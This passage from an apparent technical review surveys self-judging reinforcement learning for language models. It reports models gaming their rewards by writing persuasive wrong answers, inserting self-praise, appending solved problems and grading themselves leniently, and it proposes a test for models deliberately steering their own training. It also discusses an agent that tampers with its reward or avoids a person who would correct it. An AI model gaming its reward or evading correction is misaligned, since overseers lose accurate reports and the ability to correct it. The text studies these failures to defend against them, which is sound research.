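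The learner does not always come to persuade the judge. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B judged its own solutions to simple integrals and kept improving, although the judge accepted a slowly growing share of wrong ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a frozen judge whose scores had been adjusted to match how often answers were right, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy during training.

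The quality of the judge probably explains much of the difference. Zhou estimates the risk before training by multiplying the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share of answers that are wrong. For Qwen3-4B, that is 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. In *RLSR*, the judge accepted about 10% of bad solutions and 46% of the model's initial answers were wrong, which gives about 0.05.

Wang's results support the same conclusion. When a judge of 1.5 billion parameters scored a model a third of its size, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy on separate questions fell from 33% to 9%. With a judge of seven billion parameters, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy did not change. These judges were frozen and separate from the policy, so a model can learn to persuade a judge even when it isn't judging itself.

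### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if unsure, barely helped: Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before comparing, and counted the candidate answer as accepted only if it matched that solution. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate answer throughout.

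The pictures problem shows why this works. A judge that reads the solution sees correct steps leading to 31 and may not redo the last sum. A judge that has to commit to an answer writes 41, which doesn't match. It would accept 31 only if it made the same slip. If its own answer does not depend on the candidate, it can therefore accept wrong answers no more often than it makes mistakes:

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

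Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it worked independently, so the limit is 0.07. The earlier figure of 0.719 is about ten times that, which shows that the judge was not solving the problems independently, even though it was instructed to.

Zhou attributes the whole improvement to having the judge commit to an answer first, but the acceptance rule also changed, from the model's own score to an exact match. The ordinary judge also had to give its score before its explanation, so it may have decided without working through the problem.

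When a model judges itself by accepting answers that match its own independent answer, the check is close to a vote between two samples from one model. This worked here because the judge was right 93% of the time, while the same model answering without reasoning was right only 20% of the time. If both had the same chance to reason, they would share more mistakes, and the judge would accept those.

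The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 solutions and measured how far their acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate. Committing first reduced the excess from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with eight billion parameters, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for one with 1.7 billion. When Zhou trained a model with an independently solving judge as the reward, the judge stopped accepting wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

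### Steering what counts as reward

The remedy stops an answer from influencing how it is judged. But a learner might also influence what it will be rewarded for later. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives definitions for agents that learn their reward function while they act.

Let R be a possible reward function, h a complete history of actions and observations, and μ an environment the agent might be in. A learning process assigns each reward function a probability P(R | h).

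- The process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the history only provides evidence about the environment: P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).
- It is **unriggable** if, from any point in the history, the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows.
- It is **riggable** if the agent's policy can change that expectation.

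Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the child earns a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is the goal, but 1 for becoming a doctor if that is the goal.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Process |
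|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, they sometimes disagree, and then the career depends on which parent the child asks. The child can't predict how the answers will differ, so the expected outcome is the same with either parent. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker", asking her amounts to choosing that career.

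An agent may rig its learning even when doing so is worse under every possible goal. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it can get 10 − 1 = 9 points after asking her but only 1 point after asking the father. An agent may also refuse to learn. In a small simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money.

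The proposed remedy is to use a counterfactual reward function. Designers pick a fixed default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted from following it. The agent can still learn what that function is, but its actions can't change it. For example, suppose someone will write a reward in an envelope in an hour. An agent told to maximise whatever reward is written can write the note itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. The drawback is that designers must settle a great deal in advance, since a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

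### Classifying curiosity and self-judging

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* doesn't discuss curiosity rewards or language models that grade themselves. Applying its definitions to them requires deciding what each reward is meant to measure. A curiosity reward is meant to measure the world model's own error or progress, while a self-judging reward is meant to measure the quality of an answer.

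| Reward | Classification |
|---|---|
| Curiosity reward | uninfluenceable |
| Self-judging reward with a frozen grader | uninfluenceable |
| Self-judging reward with a grader that changes with the policy | riggable |
| The model's own written grade | riggable |

A curiosity reward always follows the same rule, which is to train the world model on everything seen so far and then reward its error or its progress. The agent's behaviour changes how much reward each place gives, so the agent can influence the reward in the everyday sense, but it can't replace the rule. An agent that watches static is therefore not rigging its reward. The reward measures exactly what its designers specified, but they chose the wrong quantity. However, this classification depends on how the process is described. If each version of the world model is treated as a separate reward function, the process counts as riggable,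 because the agent chooses what to learn and so which version comes next.

When the grader changes with the policy, the answers a model trains on affect how it later judges quality. Some policies can lead to more lenient graders than others, which makes the process riggable, meaning that the model could raise its reward by making its grader more lenient instead of giving better answers.

For self-judging, the simplest counterfactual remedy is to grade with a copy of the model from before training. The learner then cannot raise its reward by changing the grader, but it can still write answers that the grader overrates. When Zhao and colleagues froze the model that supplied their confidence reward, the policy learned to append easy, already solved problems to its answers. Having the judge answer the question before it sees the candidate answer applies the counterfactual idea to a single judgment,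 because the judge then compares the candidate with an answer that the candidate did not influence.

### Changing the judge through shared weights

Two kinds of update can change a judge that shares the policy's weights. *REAL* (2026), a method for training language models as judges, separates them. If the reward r_θ(y) depends on the parameters θ, the gradient of its average is

∇E[r_θ(y)] = E[r_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y)] + E[∇r_θ(y)]

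The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely, while the second changes the scores themselves. If a model's average grade is 3 for every answer, the first term averages to zero because no answer scores better than another, but the second still pushes the grades upward. In *REAL* the second term is useful because it moves the model's scores toward known ones. Without known scores, it directly trains the model to grade more leniently. That may be why Zhao and colleagues saw training collapse when they optimised confidence as a loss function.

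GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number and leaves out the second term. The judge still changes, because raising the probability of some answers alters the weights it uses, but the update isn't designed to produce that change. Zhao and colleagues found that a judge updated this way avoided the exploit that defeated the frozen judge.

That protection is unreliable. Under Zhao and colleagues' original settings, their larger Qwen2.5-7B model finished each problem and then started on an unrelated one, and training made this behavior worse even though the judge was changing too. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs with two other models in which the same confidence reward kept rising while accuracy on mathematics fell to zero.

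Selection can also favour changes to the judge that no single update is meant to produce. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would. In one of their tests, a program predicts two numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them increases its error now but makes the other easier to predict on the next step. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make this trade. They often did under population-based training, which trains several copies and repeatedly replaces the worst with the best.

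Each of those programs consisted of two adjustable numbers, so none of them could foresee anything. Something similar could happen to language models if developers trained several self-judging copies and kept the one that gave itself the highest grades. This would favor copies that grade leniently as well as copies that write well.

An agent that does plan ahead might go further. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent whose reward function mistakenly pays for collecting rocks. If the agent passes a certain person, that person will correct it to pay for diamonds. The agent can also change the settings itself. What it does depends on its design:

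- If it maximises all the reward it will ever receive, it changes the settings to pay for both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- If it judges plans by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, it avoids the person and keeps collecting rocks.
- If it judges plans by its current reward function but ignores future changes to it, it has no reason to tamper or to avoid correction.

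A GRPO update is most like the design that ignores future changes, because it scores answers with the current judge and gives no credit for their effect on later versions of the judge. But Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects only the reward, which is false when the same weights also write the answers.

### Telling foresight from selection

Gradient pressure is enough to explain the results in Africa's paper and in Ting and Zhou's. Inflated grades and persuasive errors earned reward immediately, so training would have favoured them even in a model without situational awareness. Evidence of deliberate influence would require behaviour that training had not already rewarded.

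One sign would be that a model accepts a lower reward now to get a more lenient judge later. Ordinary updates discourage that, so it would need another explanation. Researchers would first have to rule out selection between copies. Krueger and colleagues propose doing this with context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from its own earlier sacrifices. It removed the behaviour in their simple tests but worked poorly in a simulated news recommender. The equivalent for self-judging models would be to grade each model's answers with a judge trained on another model's answers.

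A more direct test would change only what a model is told about its training. Researchers would record which of its own answers a model picks in a neutral comparison, then ask it to grade all the answers accurately. In the first version, they would tell it that the highest-graded answers will become training data, and in the second, that the lowest-graded ones will. No training would take place, so the experiment could not reward either way of grading. A model that is merely overconfident should give the same high grades in both versions. A model that is trying to steer its training should give its preferred answers high grades in the first version and low grades in the second.

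## Whether outside checks keep the training sound

When a judge shares the policy's weights, its judgments can drift as those weights change. A policy can also learn to exploit errors in a fixed judge. Developers can add outside checks that do not depend on the learner's parameters, but researchers disagree about how much a small check helps.

He et al. call collapse "a fundamental limitation" of rewards that come entirely from the model. Other researchers report that training stays stable once they filter the problems, supply a few known answers or use a fixed judge. The two positions partly agree, since He et al. also recommend signals from outside the model. It is still unclear whether a small check prevents collapse or only delays it when the model still computes most of its own reward.

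Not every run in the experiments by He and colleagues collapsed. In one voting run, a model that had already trained on worked reasoning kept its share of correct rewards above 80% throughout. Exploration bonuses and small training sets can also prevent or postpone collapse, but neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The three checks below each bring in outside information.

| Check | What it holds fixed | Main cost |
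|---|---|---|
| Filter on the training problems | the test a problem must pass | a program that can run the test, and the loss of rejected problems |
| Known answers to some problems | what counts as correct on those problems | finding or buying the answers |
| Fixed judge | the parameters that do the grading | running a second model, whose errors also stay fixed |

### Filtering the problems

In self-play, a model writes its own problems, so a check can act on the problems instead of the rewards. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of check. Qwen3-4B-Base served both as proposer, writing a short Python program and an input, and as solver, predicting what the program would print. A filter on the problems ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if it finished and printed the same thing both times. With the filter off, every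 response in a readable format entered the pool.

Pu and colleagues rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreement among its 16 samples. With agreement, an answer shared by k of the samples received a reward of k/16. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate, so it was higher for harder problems. To calculate that rate, they compared the solver's answers either with the true output or with the output the proposer had claimed.

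They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one integer value. This removed some complications of Python, such as programs that print a set in a different order each time.

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | about 14% | about 53% |
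| On | true output | true output | 71% | 61% |
| On | true output | agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | claimed output | agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | true output | true output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | claimed output | true output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | true output | agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | claimed output | agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, the Python runs improved under every reward tested, even when neither role's reward used the true output. All four runs collapsed without the filter, even when both rewards used the true output, because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed between executions. The recorded "true" output was therefore no longer a reliable answer.

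In the small language, a solver rewarded for true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter, and only the runs with agreement rewards got clearly worse. The claim that no reward is enough without a filter holds for Python but not for the small language. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the small language's interpreter, which already rules out ambiguous outputs. The test set had only 150 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The falls to 38% and 18% are far outside that margin, but the gains with the filter are close to it.

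Pu and colleagues also report a paradoxical result in Python. With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converged faster. A proposer scored against its own claims can instead earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output. But both Python runs ended near zero, and in the small language the run with the true output ended higher, at 38% compared with 18%. Only one run is reported per configuration, so the difference in speed could be due to chance.

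Training still worked when the filter missed some bad programs. Pu and colleagues let through a random share of the programs that should have failed, in runs where neither reward used the true output. Accuracy was 67.4% with no leak, 65.1% when 20% of the bad programs got through, and 0.4% at 40%. A 5% leak from the start did almost no harm, but when they trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then let in 5%, accuracy had dropped to 42.0% by step 450. Either a late leak is worse or the results vary a lot between runs.

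A strict filter also limits how long the model can keep learning. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool. In the run where both rewards used the true output, learning slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440.

It's less clear how far the result applies outside programming. The filter has to run each program, which also reveals the right answer, so Pu and colleagues could have rewarded correct outputs without any extra runs. A filter would be more useful if it could check that a question was well posed without computing the answer. Filtering out invalid programs also can't correct a consistent mistake. If the solver always treats Python's `range(5)` as including 5, a valid program still passes the filter, and the solver's wrong answers agree with each other.

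The runs were also short. The solver trained for at most 700 steps of eight problems each, or 5,600 problems counting repeats. In the most stable settings of He and colleagues, voting collapsed only after about 64,000 problems. Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs collapsed much earlier, so the filter clearly helped, but a longer filtered run might still have failed.

### A few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model judged its own solutions, using its current parameters, by answering the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log-probability of a yes:

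r(x, y; θ) = log p_θ(yes | x, y)

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as high as with training on known answers. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training the model, its accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging its verdicts with those of three frozen models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

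They then put the correct answer into the judge's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%. The judge was still the model in training, but on those problems it could compare the solution with the correct answer.

Rentschler and Roberts think the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. Their formula suggests another reason why so few might be enough. Suppose the model's solutions have become so persuasive that, on an unlabelled problem, the judge gives one solution a 99% chance of being correct and another 98%. The rewards differ by 0.01. On a labelled problem, the judge might give 99% to a right solution and 0.1% to a wrong one, a reward difference of 6.9. The labelled problem then has about 680 times as much influence, enough for 1% of the problems to outweigh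 the other 99%.

This works because Rentschler and Roberts leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would make the advantages on both problems about the same size. Repeating the 1% experiment with standard GRPO would show whether the result depends on leaving it out.

### Choosing which answers to buy

In another experiment, training collapsed even with known answers for 20% of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO. They chose the 20% at random and used the model's own majority vote for the rest.

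Several differences could explain the conflict with the 1% result. The DAPO problems are much harder than those in GSM8K, so more votes are wrong. If votes are wrong on 60% of the problems, labelling a random fifth of all problems still leaves 48% with a wrong label. Wang, Lu and colleagues also used standard GRPO, which gave labelled problems no extra influence, and supplied the answers through the reward instead of showing them to a judge.

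Some answers are worth more than others. Let Aᵢ be the advantage that answer i would receive with the known label, and Ãᵢ the advantage it receives with the voted one. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a label by

gap = √( Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)² )

In the earlier example, five of eight samples give 12, three give 15, and 15 is correct. Using the known answer instead of the majority vote reverses the sign of every advantage, which gives a gap of 5.66, the largest possible with eight samples. If none of the eight samples is correct, all the advantages under the known answer are zero, and the gap is 2.83. Labels are therefore most worth buying for problems that the model often solves but where the majority vote is wrong.

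Calculating the gap requires the answer, so the researchers trained two small classifiers to estimate the gap beforehand. The classifiers use features such as the length of the model's answers, how much those answers disagree, and the model's internal activations. The first estimates whether the vote is right, and the problems whose votes it rates most reliable keep their voted labels. The second chooses which of the remaining problems to buy answers for. Training ignores the rest.

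The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Every method that bought labels had a budget of 20%.

| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Known answers for random problems, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Known answers where the true gap was largest, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
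| Known answers chosen by the classifiers, plus trusted votes | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Known answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels added almost nothing to voting. The classifiers came within about one point of full labelling for two of the models and about four points for the third. The classifiers also did better than choosing by the true gap, probably because that method kept training on every remaining vote, whether right or wrong.

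Leaving doubtful problems out of training seems to matter as much as buying answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues found that every other method of choosing which problems to label worked better when the model trained only on the bought answers than when it also trained on its own votes for the remaining problems. Like the experiments by Pu and colleagues, this suggests that the choice of training data can matter more than the reward formula. But removing the trusted votes from Wang, Lu and colleagues' own method made all three models worse, so self-judging did add something to the known answers.

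Rentschler and Roberts found another case where self-judging helps. They trained a model to answer questions about short passages, then tested it on passages that contradict common knowledge. Training on known answers gave 61.8% accuracy on this test. Adding the model's own verdict on whether the passage supported its answer raised that to 70.4%, but accuracy on the original kinds of question fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

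### A judge that does not change

The fixed network in random network distillation only has to stay the same, but a fixed judge also has to judge correctly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests a judge from the company FuturixAI, whose researchers also ran the experiments. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge was a separate, frozen model about 15 times as large.

The researchers wanted the judge's scores to be accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 would be correct. If p is the judge's original probability that an answer is correct, the reward is

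r = σ( a · log[p/(1 − p)] + b )

With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, an overconfident 0.80 becomes 0.60. The researchers chose a and b using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept them fixed. They trained the policy without using known answers.

After 100 steps, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on known answers and 72.8% for random rewards. Throughout training, the average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A judge that used the same underlying model but took its score from the probability of the next token scored 0.09 to 0.13 too low.

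The result was weaker on 1,758 hard problems, which the untrained policy solved at most three times in eight. The judge assigned answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were, so its calibration did not carry over to these problems. Training on them raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with known answers. The judge still accepted only 9% to 10% of wrong answers, and that share did not grow during training.

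Calibration alone can't stop reward hacking. As long as *a* is positive, the formula never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a persuasive wrong answer still scores higher than a less persuasive right one. The judge's accuracy probably contributed more to the stability. The main run was also too short to rule out later trouble, because its 100 steps covered only 3,200 of the 5,584 training problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained with a voting reward, accuracy rose for at least 400 steps before it fell. When Rentschler and Roberts used frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma-3 models as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined.

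### What developers report

Developers of large models now combine self-judging with outside checks. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model that learned both from verifiable rewards and from evaluating its own outputs. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, the verifiable rewards covered mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compared pairs of answers. The same model is both judge and policy, so training on the verifiable tasks also changes the judge. That might keep its judgments of mathematics accurate, but it is less obvious why that training would improve its judgments of stories.

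*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses the policy as the judge. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model scores its own work against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains its judging as well as its answers. According to the paper, this needs only a "minimal set" of human annotations and produces robust scores. The paper describes rules and test cases as sufficient for tasks that are easy to verify. He and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek system, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, as further evidence that a model can reward itself accurately when checking is easier than solving.

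In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team trained a language model to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal or a website, would return after each action. A language model judge, apparently separate from the policy, scored each prediction on five criteria, for a total between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and gave either 0 or 25. The team combined the two scores in a ratio of nine to one.

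The policy learned to praise itself, inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. The Qwen team credits the program's checks with counteracting this, but they make up only a tenth of the reward, which may not be enough. If the ratio describes the weights on each prediction, a prediction that fails the program's check loses 2.5 points but gains 4.5 if the judge's score rises by one point on each of the five criteria. The team also told the judge to require exact matches for predictable content and hid the model's reasoning from it, so the effect of the program's checks alone is unknown.

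*Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a newer system, Kimi K3, whose judge writes its own criteria and ranks answers in a tournament, but does not specify whether that judge is the policy itself. It also says that the developers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 do not report whether their judges' scores are calibrated. These systems show that companies consider self-judging useful alongside other rewards. Developers would have to publish runs with each check removed to show which one keeps the training stable.

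### Detecting trouble

The most direct way to detect a problem is to keep a set of labelled problems out of training and measure accuracy on it regularly. A small set can reveal a collapse but not a slow decline, because the margin of error is too large. At 70% accuracy, it is about 9 points with 100 problems and about 3 with 1,000. Stopping when accuracy starts to fall can save the model, as Rentschler and Roberts point out, but it doesn't remove the weakness the policy was exploiting. Using the set to decide when to stop also makes it an outside check on training, so a fair final test needs different problems.

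The choice of test problems matters too. When Pu and colleagues let 40% of the bad programs through their filter, accuracy on a mixed set of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, but accuracy on the task the model was training on had fallen to 0.4%. The mixed average did not show this collapse because it included easier and less closely related problems.

A second warning sign is a growing gap between the average reward and true accuracy. In the same experiments, a leak of 5% widened this gap on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. The gap can therefore reveal a problem early, but a large gap doesn't mean accuracy has already fallen.

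A small gap can also be misleading. If half the answers are right and the judge rewards only the wrong ones, the average reward equals the accuracy and the gap is zero. Individual rewards are therefore worth checking too, as He and colleagues do with reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those an answer key would have given.

They also use reward accuracy to test models before training. They train a copy of the model with a voting reward until reward accuracy falls below 1%, and call that point the **collapse step**. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on known answers. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. Together, the tests used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on known answers.

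He and colleagues say that the test needs no known answers, but measuring reward accuracy requires them, even though the voting reward does not. The collapse step also can't show when to stop a real run, because it depends on the training settings and because a model whose rewards are 99% wrong is already ruined. It is more useful for choosing between models than for monitoring one during training.

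### Delay or prevention

A longer experiment could show whether a small check prevents collapse or only delays it. Researchers could train Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, where voting is known to fail, and supply known answers for 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the problems. Each run would last several thousand steps, well past the point where voting alone collapses, and would be repeated with different random seeds. If more labels only delay the collapse, the limit that He and colleagues describe still applies. If accuracy levels off and stays there once the share of labeled problems is large enough, the check has removed that limit.

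Each run would need a matching run that trained only on the labelled problems. If the two did equally well, self-judging would be adding nothing. Researchers should also repeat the runs with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and with both voting and verdict rewards, to explain why 1% was nearly enough in one experiment and 20% failed in another.

The filter needs a similar test on problems it can identify as well-posed without solving them. In all these runs, the hidden test should include problems unlike the labelled ones, because a model might learn to give accurate answers to problems like those and merely persuasive answers to others.
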